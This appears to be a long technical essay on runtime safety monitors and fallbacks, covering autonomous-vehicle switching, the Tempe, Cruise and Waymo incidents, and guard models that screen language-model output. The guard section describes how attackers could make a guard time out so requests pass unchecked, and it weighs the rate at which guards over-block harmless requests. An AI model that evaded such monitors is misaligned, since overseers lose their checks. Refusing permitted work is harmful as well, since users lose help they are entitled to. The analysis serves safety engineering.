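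Smoothing the data instead of the alarms involves the same trade-off. Jäger and colleagues estimate the path's curvature from nearby points. When they use few points, noise sets off false alarms, and when they use many, the estimate can miss a sharp bend.

It may be better to make the first response mild, so that a false alarm does little harm. For example, a car could ease off the accelerator after one failed check and brake only after the third.

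### Switching back

If the complex controller resumes as soon as the alarm stops, control may switch back and forth between it and the backup. The car 50 m from the obstacle brakes for a tenth of a second, which slows it to 19.5 m/s with 48.0 m to go. The monitor's limit at that speed is 47.8 m, so the alarm stops and the complex controller resumes, speeds the car up and sets off the next alarm. Engineers call this chattering. It wears out the machinery, and the backup never has enough time to finish its manoeuvre.

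The remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for resuming normal operation than for leaving it. Suppose the complex controller may resume only when the gap exceeds the monitor's limit by 5 m. The car then brakes for two seconds, and the complex controller takes over again at 10 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle.

The robot in the path-following study returns to its main controller only in a small region around the path, well inside the recoverable set. Shrinking that region further made no systematic difference in simulation, so extra hysteresis may add little when the limits for leaving and resuming the main controller are already far apart.

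Resuming automatically is reasonable after a single bad command, because the monitor's model still holds. After a failed model check, the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that resuming is safe. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, slowing down doesn't restore them, and the monitor will keep using the wrong stopping distance until somebody corrects it.

### Switching on an estimated risk

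Many learned systems have no computed set of recoverable states. They switch when an estimate of risk passes a threshold.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a simulated car a risk budget for each trip, where risk means getting too close to other vehicles. At each step, the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the car may take 0.1 per step. If it has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 2/50 = 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers the limit further. When the learned controller proposes an action above the limit, the software substitutes a safer one.

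Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a reduction of about 92 per cent. The reduction ranged from 84 per cent at an intersection to 96 per cent on a racetrack. The accompanying theorem guarantees that every executed action stays within the limit, but only if such an action always exists. No such action exists for a car travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from an obstacle. The software can then only take the least risky action available, which may still end in a crash.

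Könighofer and colleagues describe absolute and relative thresholds for blocking risky actions. An absolute threshold can block every action. A relative threshold compares each action with the best one available, so it always leaves at least one action, though that action isn't necessarily safe.

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) switch to a second learned policy when the estimated risk is too high. With the switch, their search found 63 violations instead of 94 in a maze, and 57 instead of 86 in a navigation task. The same learned estimate triggered the switch and flagged the violations, so the counts leave out any violations it missed.

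Switching to a fallback can evidently make a system look safer in verification than it is. Before the researchers added the switch, a model checker, which searches a simplified map of the policy's behaviour, found violations in both tasks. Afterwards it found none, although dozens remained.

Estimated risk may also rise too late. *SAFER* (2026) examines a driving planner with a learned estimate of collision probability. For one recorded crash, the estimate began to rise about 0.8 seconds before the impact and reached only 0.33 just before it, so a threshold of 0.5 would never have triggered a switch. Even if the system had switched as soon as the estimate began to rise, a car braking at 5 m/s² could have stopped for a stationary obstacle only from 8 m/s or less. The planner chose to brake when given the situation before that crash, but this was a single decision on recorded data. After a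 round of retraining, the system committed fewer infractions but got stuck in 11.0 per cent of episodes, up from 6.6 per cent.

### Matching the response to the failure

Stopping is only one possible response, and often not the best. The right one depends on what the failed check has put in doubt.

| What has gone wrong | Response | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The controller chose a forbidden action | Choose a permitted one | The model still holds and a permitted action exists |
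| The world differs from the model by a known amount | Widen the margins | The system is still recoverable with the new margins |
| The sensors see less far or less clearly | Slow down | The car can stop within the distance it can still see |
| The model is wrong by an unknown amount | Stop | The brakes work and the stopping place is safe |
| The rules conflict or don't cover the situation | Hand over to a person | The system can stay safe until the person takes over |

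For the first row, the system may also let the complex controller try again before overriding it, if there is time.

Wider margins help only if the system detects the problem early. With brakes that deliver 4 m/s², the monitor's limit at 20 m/s rises from 50 to 60 m. If the car detects the problem at 55 m, it is too late, because half a second later it is at 45 m and needs 50 m to stop.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) defines six ordered states for platoons, where automated vehicles closely follow one that a person drives. In the lowest state, the vehicle drives normally. The next two call for caution, and the two after that for slowing down and braking hard. In the last, the perception network is unreliable, and the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. This makes sense if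 the simpler mode doesn't need the camera network that has just failed.

The trigger for that last state would need care, though. The system treats an image of a traffic sign as unreliable if any of its three colour channels fails a statistical test at the 1 per cent level. Each test rejects about 1 per cent of ordinary images, so the three together reject between 1 and 3 per cent. At ten images a second, this would cause a false alarm every 3 to 10 seconds.

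*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a gentler fallback that slows down and keeps to the lane, so the car may still finish its trip. *AutoAgent0* tested a driving model on unusual situations in a simulator, with a rule-based check on each planned path. At first the system could only brake when a path failed the check. The researchers then improved its perception, and finally let a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, choose among manoeuvres such as reversing or driving around the obstacle. The same rules checked each manoeuvre before the car carried it out.

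| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule check and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With a choice of manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Braking prevented most of the collisions but left some cars stranded, so fewer finished their routes. Cars with a choice of manoeuvres reached their destination more often, but had almost three times the collision rate of cars that could only brake. When the software instead picked manoeuvres at random, it did worse than braking on both measures, completing 73.0 per cent of routes with 0.210 collisions per route.

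I would therefore not call the last system safer than the one above it. It is more useful, but whether that justifies the extra collisions depends on how severe they are and how dangerous it is to stand still in traffic.

### Handing over to a person

A person can deal with situations that no rule covers, but first has to look up, understand what is happening and act. If a driver takes 5 seconds to do this, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m before the driver acts and needs another 40 m to stop. The car must therefore handle those 100 m by itself, and it also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. Handing over to the driver suits problems that the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of the area it has maps for, but not an obstacle 50 m away.

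The 5 seconds are an assumption. Engineers have to measure how long drivers need to take over, including the slowest cases, when the request comes while they are busy with something else. The experiments by Jäger and colleagues and by Tomashevskiy provide no evidence on this, because in both, software takes over from software.

Even a software fallback can be slow. In *AutoAgent0*, the vision-language model typically took 4.2 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 84 m. The simulator paused while the model ran, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results don't show that the system could protect a real car during that delay. A remote human operator would face the same problem, because the scene would change while they studied it.

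Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. In one of his examples, a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery has to keep them safe whatever buttons they press. By the same reasoning, a car that hands control to its driver has replaced one unverified controller with another, so the verified backup should stay ready. The exception is an alarm about the backup's own assumptions, because the driver may then make better decisions than the backup.

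Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that asking for help less often may cut costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. Asking too often also reduces safety, because a driver who has answered 360 false alarms may not hurry to answer the next one.

### When there is no safe stop

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a preset manoeuvre as its backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. A state is recoverable if the manoeuvre, started now, would clear the ground. For illustration, an aircraft descending at 50 m/s that can slow its descent by 10 m/s every second loses 125 m before it levels off. A one-second delay adds 50 m, so the monitor has to act at 175 m or higher.

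Someone or something still has to fly the aircraft after the manoeuvre, so airliners keep several simpler control modes in reserve. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists Normal, Alternate and Direct Laws on Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380, plus a mechanical backup. The modes after Normal Law give the pilots less automatic protection but keep the aircraft controllable, as a fallback must when it can't bring the system to rest.

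Le and colleagues also studied a simulated insulin controller, but reported no results for switching to a fallback there. Dangerously low blood sugar develops some time after the doses that cause it, and switching to a safer policy doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received. The monitor would have to predict the effect of each dose before the controller gives it, over a much longer period than the half-second that matters for a car.

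### Block, ask or reroute

Unlike cars, language-model services can usually wait. Könighofer and colleagues consider a safety analysis with no guaranteed time limit suitable only where pausing does no harm, and delaying a reply that nobody has read yet is generally harmless. The service is in a recoverable state until the text reaches the user. If it displays each word as the model writes it, an alarm at the 200th word comes after the user has seen the first 199. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the last recoverable moment is just before it takes an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

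The simplest fallback is to block the text and send a fixed refusal. Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct similarly instructs its models to fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. But refusing isn't always safe. Someone who asks what to do after an overdose needs an answer, so the fallback for such requests should at least include emergency advice.

The service can also ask a person. In the angry-email example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the model may raise its concern, and the user then decides. This works when the user would regret the result, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants to harm somebody else. Those cases need a reviewer outside the conversation, who may take minutes or hours, so the service has to hold the reply or action until the reviewer decides.

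A third option is to reroute the request to another model, either a more cautious one or a less capable one whose mistakes could do less damage. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the backup model has not been verified. It may also repeat the first model's error, since different language models often make the same mistakes. The service should therefore check the second answer too, and return the fixed refusal if that check fails. The refusal serves as the verified backup because engineers know its exact wording in advance.

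### When the guard gives no answer

A guard model can time out, crash or return output that the software can't read. When that happens, the service can either let the text through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, the guard fails on one request in 1,000, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. If the service fails open, 1,000 requests a day go unchecked, and about one of them is harmful. If it fails closed, it turns away about 999 harmless requests to stop that one. Failing open looks better, but only while the failures are random. If attackers discover that very long messages make the guard time out, they will send them, and many of the unchecked requests will be harmful.

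A reasonable compromise is to fail closed for irreversible actions and the most dangerous subjects, and to fail open for ordinary conversation. Designers should make this choice deliberately, because the software will do one or the other even if nobody chooses. The VeriPhy code for the small robot fails closed, since it treats "unknown" as a failed check. PL-Guard leans toward failing open, since it keeps the draft if no rule reaches the threshold. A Simplex monitor that crashes without warning also fails open, unless the backup takes over whenever the monitor's regular all-clear signal stops.

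Both failing closed and an overcautious guard can cause over-blocking. At the error rates in the PL-Guard experiment, if 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, PL-Guard would prevent 55 more harmful answers than the language model acting as judge. It would also refuse about 92,000 more harmless requests, or nearly 1,700 for each additional harmful answer prevented. The ratio would probably be lower in practice, because the test's harmless prompts include ones that merely sound dangerous, and ordinary users send fewer of those. Refusing 1,700 harmless requests may be worth it to prevent an answer with instructions that could kill many people, but it clearly isn't worth it to prevent a mildly rude one.

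Even a small error rate is a problem in long tasks. If a guard wrongly flags one step in 1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A service that stops at the first alarm would therefore abandon most such tasks needlessly. It could instead block only the flagged step, let the agent propose another, and call a person if the guard rejects that one too.

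## Fallbacks in road service: requirements and incidents

Most rules for automated vehicles treat stopping as the safe response to trouble. The usual term, minimal risk condition, comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. It means the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name promises too much. The condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash, and J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. Arizona's 2018 definition, which appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), asks for a "reasonably safe state" after a failure of the driving system, and gives a complete stop as an example. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport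 accidents in the United States.)

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stays available. If the car asks the driver to take over and the driver does not respond, the car must start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation that also covers vehicles without a driver.

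Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Article doesn't prescribe a specific one. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which most high-risk systems must comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, because cars fall under separate type-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

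None of these provisions specifies how a vehicle should decide whether a particular stop is safe, or what happens when many vehicles stop at once, and both questions have mattered in service.

### Tempe, 2018: a new label erased the track

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph), with an operator in the driver's seat.

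Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that type usually go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

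| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
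| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Declares an emergency and delays braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Its designers had not allowed for people intending to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators occasionally encountered such people and were trained to expect them.

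Uber designed the braking delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very sudden change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second. It would then brake up to its limit if this could still prevent the crash. If it couldn't, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so a slightly worse emergency could produce much weaker braking.

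The NTSB's speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. If the car had started braking then, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond before delivering a full 7 m/s² of deceleration, it would have reached the point of impact at about 11 m/s instead of 17. This rough estimate ignores Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, but it shows why slowing down is worthwhile even when a crash is unavoidable.

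### Which check could have caught it

By about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was still some 72 m away, the person's label had gone from "other" to "vehicle" and apparently back to "other". A person doesn't change from one kind of object to another, so an assertion like the one that flags a heart monitor for switching between diagnoses could have checked for these changes.

That would have been early enough even under Uber's own restrictions. The car would have traveled 20 m during the one-second delay and another 42 m while its braking built up at the permitted rate and then held at 7 m/s², for a total of 62 m. But the check would have helped only if an alarm made the car brake, or at least keep the woman's earlier positions. The NTSB didn't test such a check, and how often it would have raised false alarms in ordinary traffic is unknown.

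A model monitor could have raised the alarm even earlier. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the object would stay still. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved 1.4 m in that time. If the sensors were accurate enough, comparing the prediction with her next few measured positions should have shown that the prediction was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that better tracking would have changed the outcome. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had made several changes by then, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

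### The backups that were missing

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17, mainly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

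With that backup off, the operator was the only fallback left. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. The software gave no alert when the braking delay began, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The tracking fault is established, but this finding doesn't depend on it. The contributing factors the NTSB listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB also concluded that the software's limits were foreseeable and that Uber should have provided further layers of protection.

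### San Francisco, 2023: a pullover with someone underneath

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After a collision, its software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a partly redacted analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began braking only in the last quarter of a second and struck her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s). It ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds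 after the impact, with her underneath.

The car started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her about 6 m, reaching 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s), and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The root cause of the second movement was an error in classifying the collision. Just before the impact, the lidars that fed the collision detector picked up only the woman's raised leg, and the detector placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. This triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

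The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software determined that the car still had to move. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact, though this is an inference from Exponent's account, not a test result.

The classification problem seen in Tempe did not affect this manoeuvre. Cruise's tracking software could no longer classify the woman reliably, but its collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. This cautious choice didn't help because the woman's estimated position was wrong.

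### Evidence that the car did not use

Several of the car's signals conflicted with a side impact. Its software had braked because it detected occupied space ahead. The anti-lock brakes had reacted when the wheel went over the woman. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

One possible check compares the reason for braking with the judged point of impact. If the car brakes for something directly ahead and hits something a quarter of a second later, a judgment of "side impact" should require strong evidence. Another check would require the software to account for any person who disappears. The flicker assertion for video wouldn't be enough, because it is triggered only when the missing object reappears. Here the software would have needed a rule that a person last seen next to the bumper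 may be under the car until there is evidence that they are elsewhere. Nobody has published a test of either check on the crash data, and the second would sometimes immobilise a car for no reason.

A cruder check eventually stopped the car by detecting that it wasn't moving as expected, though the software never identified the cause. The woman's body resisted the movement, so the left rear wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others. After 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state, and it came to rest 3 seconds later. Koopman notes that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). He also disputes the description of this response as an "immediate stop", since Cruise's documents describe the degraded state as gradual slowing.

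Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote assistant's approval before it moved again. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact and saw the car already pulling over. It had paused for 0.05 seconds before moving, which was too short for them to intervene.

Analysts agree less about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had requested braking when she landed in its lane. But it still concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it. Koopman puts more weight on the missed warning signs, since the car had tracked her until she stopped in front of the Nissan but didn't account for a possible collision between them. Neither view changes the finding about the pullover. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and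 would not have driven on without investigating.

### One defect in 950 cars

All the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share any wrong premise in it. Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At the estimated rate, that distance would produce between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average, so road testing on that scale would probably have missed the defect. At the same rate, a fleet of 950 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have one such collision every two and a half months to two years on average.

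An operator can suspend service across its whole fleet as a fallback, but doing so in time also depends on timely information. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not explain it to regulators in their first meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere two days later. Its review of how the failure might recur had taken about three weeks, and until the pause it still had driverless cars on the road with the same collision software.

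NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, analysed 2,759 reports in its investigation of Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It closed the investigation because the recall was meant to address the defect and Cruise had ceased business, which is a weaker conclusion than a finding that the repaired system was safe.

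### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car would first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service. That figure shows that many cars got through, but it doesn't measure how many others waited or for how long.

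Requesting help is a sensible fallback for one car that has detected something unusual, because the car is already stopped and waiting half a minute does little harm. It becomes a problem when the same event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote workers, who each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which comes to about 7 requests a minute, and there is hardly any queue. If the power fails, and each car meets a dark signal every 5 minutes of driving and asks for help at one in four, the fleet sends 40 requests a minute.

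A waiting car meets no further signals, so the queue stops growing when about half the fleet is in it. The 400 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, the workers can just keep up, and each car waits about 20 minutes. Real delays would be worse, since waiting cars block other traffic and may block the remaining taxis too.

If the cars requested a remote check at only one dark signal in ten, they would send 16 requests a minute and most of the queue would disappear. A modest increase in each car's confidence can therefore greatly shorten the queue for the whole fleet. But remote workers would also check fewer crossings, so the operator needs evidence that the cars handle dark signals well on their own.

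Other remedies don't require more confidence. The operator could stop sending cars into the blackout, or make them pull out of the traffic lane before they ask remote staff for help. It could also set a time limit after which the car uses another fallback, such as turning right and leaving the junction. These are design suggestions, and a test of them has to include the whole fleet, the remote staff and an event that affects many cars at once, because testing one car at a time would miss the main problem.

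### How the three failures differ

| Incident | What was inconsistent | Whether the system detected it | What the response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Successive labels and predictions for one person | Only the coming collision, 1.2 seconds before impact | An alert operator would take over |
| Cruise | A side impact with an obstacle detected in front | Only a later mismatch in wheel rotation | Moving out of traffic would reduce the risk |
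| Waymo | Normal signal operation with a dark signal | Yes, at the junction | A remote worker would answer promptly |

The first two rows are based on vehicle data and detailed investigations, though Cruise paid for the investigation of its own crash. The Waymo row is based mainly on the company's explanation, and the comparison is an interpretation.

Cruise's car moved without waiting for a person, while Waymo's cars waited for people who couldn't answer fast enough. How long a car should wait depends on how much harm a wrong move could do and how much harm the stopped car is doing. After hitting a person, a car should stay still until somebody has checked, even if it blocks a lane for 20 minutes, because moving could kill. At a dark traffic signal, the same wait adds much less safety and may hold up an ambulance.

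All three responses also relied on a condition that nothing checked in time. Uber's software delayed braking without confirming that the operator was watching. Cruise's software drove the car off without confirming that the space under it was clear. Waymo's cars needed an available worker when they requested help, but a queue had already formed by the time many of them did so. Engineers can monitor such conditions the same way they monitor assumptions about the brakes. For example, a fleet operator could track the expected waiting time for remote help and change the cars' behaviour before the wait gets too long.

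### Recalls and restrictions in 2026

Later incidents suggest that detection remains at least as large a problem as the fallback itself. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued the recall in June after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The failure resembles Tempe more than the power cut, because the closed ramps contradicted the assumption that the route was open, yet the cars seem to have carried on when they should have stopped or turned away.

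In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that kept meeting situations they had no script for as the company expanded to 15 American cities. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November after a string of incidents, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. One of its cars had tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to slow traffic.

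Waymo issued another recall that month, which covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The second problem matters during power cuts, when police often take over from the signals. A car that has become quicker to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop must still notice a police officer directing traffic, whose instructions override that rule.

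The freeway suspension is a fleet-wide fallback, milder than Cruise's complete pause because the taxis keep running on slower roads. It makes sense only if the fault is confined to freeways, but an officer's hand signals can cause trouble on any street.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports new state requirements for licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. A car stopped in front of a fire station can block emergency vehicles and still meet the definition of a minimal risk condition, so the fallback has to include a plan for moving it.

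## Repairing a refuted model and returning it to use

When a model monitor's check fails, the car still has to act, but it can no longer rely on its model to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The software can run a fixed fail-safe action, let the learned controller act without restriction, or switch to another model that still fits the sensor readings. These responses keep different parts of the original guarantee, and only the third starts to repair the model.

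### Braking or letting the learner act

When the check fails, ModelPlex triggers a fail-safe action such as braking. The proof that this action works relies on the model that has just failed, so the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the world departs from the model, as Fulton and Platzer (2018) note in *Safe AI for CPS*. Without that limit, braking is still a sensible choice, but the proof no longer shows that it will work.

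The second course is justified speculative control, from Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). The shield switches off when the model monitor's check fails, and the learner may then take any action. The argument is that a wrong model gives no good reason to forbid anything and may even forbid the manoeuvre that would help. The safety theorem covers only the time before the check fails.

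They tested the method on a simulated cruise control, starting the trained controller from 12,848 different states. With an accurate model, the safe controller never crashed, while an ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,000 of those states. However, the safe controller was so cautious that, after 1,000 training steps, it lost the car it was supposed to follow in 98 per cent of cases. They then added a disturbance that had a 5 per cent chance of suddenly shortening the gap between the cars. The safe controller crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, depending on how long it had trained, and the ordinary learner again crashed from more than 10,000.

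After an alarm, one variant rewarded the learner for returning to states that the model describes. At a disturbance probability of 50 per cent, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34.

These results provide little evidence about whether a learner should act freely after an alarm. At the 5 per cent setting the model was right most of the time, so the restrictions usually applied. The comparison was also with a learner that never had restrictions, rather than with the obvious alternative, a car that brakes after every alarm.

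### Keeping several models

The third course is model update learning, which Fulton and Platzer (2019) introduced in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. The software starts with several models of the world, each with its own proof and its own monitors. In every round it does three things:

1. It deletes each model that the last movement contradicts.
2. It finds the actions that all the remaining models permit.
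3. It lets the learner choose one of these.

By the theorem, the car then stays safe if two main conditions hold. At least one of the starting models must be accurate and have a valid proof, and there must always be an action that all the remaining models permit. Nobody needs to know which model is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the software never deletes it. Every action the car takes has therefore passed that model's controller monitor, so the model's proof covers the whole trip.

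The second condition can fail when one model requires the car to brake and another forbids it.

Suppose three candidate models put the car's deceleration under full braking at 4, 6 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, ignoring reaction time, the car would need 50, 33 or 25 m to stop. At first it must allow 50 m, because the most pessimistic model sets the limit. It then brakes fully for half a second where there is plenty of room. The models predict a loss of 2, 3 and 4 m/s. The car measures a loss of 3.1 m/s, accurate to within 0.5 m/s, so the software deletes the first and third models, and the car may now allow 33 m.

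A shorter test might not have distinguished the models. Over a fifth of a second, the predicted speed losses are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 m/s, and a reading of 1.2 fits all three. An active version of the method therefore favours actions that distinguish the models, as long as every remaining model permits them. If such an action exists in every state, the method eventually eliminates a wrong model with probability 1. If none exists, the car may stay more cautious than necessary, but it remains safe.

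If none of the candidate models is accurate, deleting the refuted ones can leave an unsafe model in use. Suppose the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², which is not among the candidates. Half a second of braking reduces the speed by 2.5 m/s, but the sensor may report 2.9. That reading rules out the models for 4 and 8 m/s² and keeps the one for 6. The car then allows 33 m to stop when it needs 40, and could hit an obstacle at about 8 m/s.

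If a later test measures 2.2 m/s, the algorithm deletes the last model too, and no guarantee remains. The algorithm as published permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so when no models remain, it permits every action. Engineers have to add a separate instruction to use the fallback in that case. *Safe AI for CPS* allows switching to an unverified model when all the verified ones have failed, but only as a last resort.

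Deleting a model also causes trouble when conditions change. If the car deletes the 4 m/s² model on a dry road and rain then starts, it no longer has the model it needs. In one of Fulton and Platzer's simulations, the software restores the full set of models when the car leaves an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing. A real car could restore them when the wipers come on.

Their other experiment compares the second and third courses directly. In a simulated cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied every acceleration, and its value changed in each of 1,000 episodes. Model update learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and earned more reward. I take this as good evidence that deleting models works better than free speculation when the right model is among the candidates, as it was here.

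### Learning a bound

A car whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² falls between two candidates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids such gaps with a single proof that leaves the bounds on unknown quantities unspecified. As measurements come in, the software tightens the bounds and allows the car more freedom, without a new proof.

Suppose the car starts with a safe lower bound of 4 m/s² on its braking, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Engineers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the new bound is wrong, which requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. One reading of 6 gives a bound of only 3.6, so the car keeps the old one. The average of 25 independent readings has a fifth of the standard deviation, so an average of 6 gives a bound of 5.5 and a stopping distance of 36 m. If the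 average is 5, the bound is 4.5 and the car allows 44 m, which is enough to stop.

Under the theorem, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the total risk that engineers accept. Each new estimate uses up part of ε, and once none is left, the bounds stay as they are. The software must also choose which measurements to use without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the readings that make the brakes look strong.

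All this assumes that the real system belongs to the family of models in the proof. In the example, the brakes' strength must not change between the measurement and the emergency. Feng and colleagues also handle some quantities that vary, such as the slope of a railway track, but only when there is a known limit on how quickly they vary.

Other shields learn the probabilities of outcomes while the system runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in most of the environments it tested, such a shield had about as many safety violations as one given the true model. That is a good empirical result, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that provable safety also needs a formal guarantee of the learned model's accuracy.

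### Changing the model and the proof together

If no existing model fits, engineers need a new one, and the old proof doesn't cover it. A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and produces a changed model with its own proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* describes five general updates of this kind.

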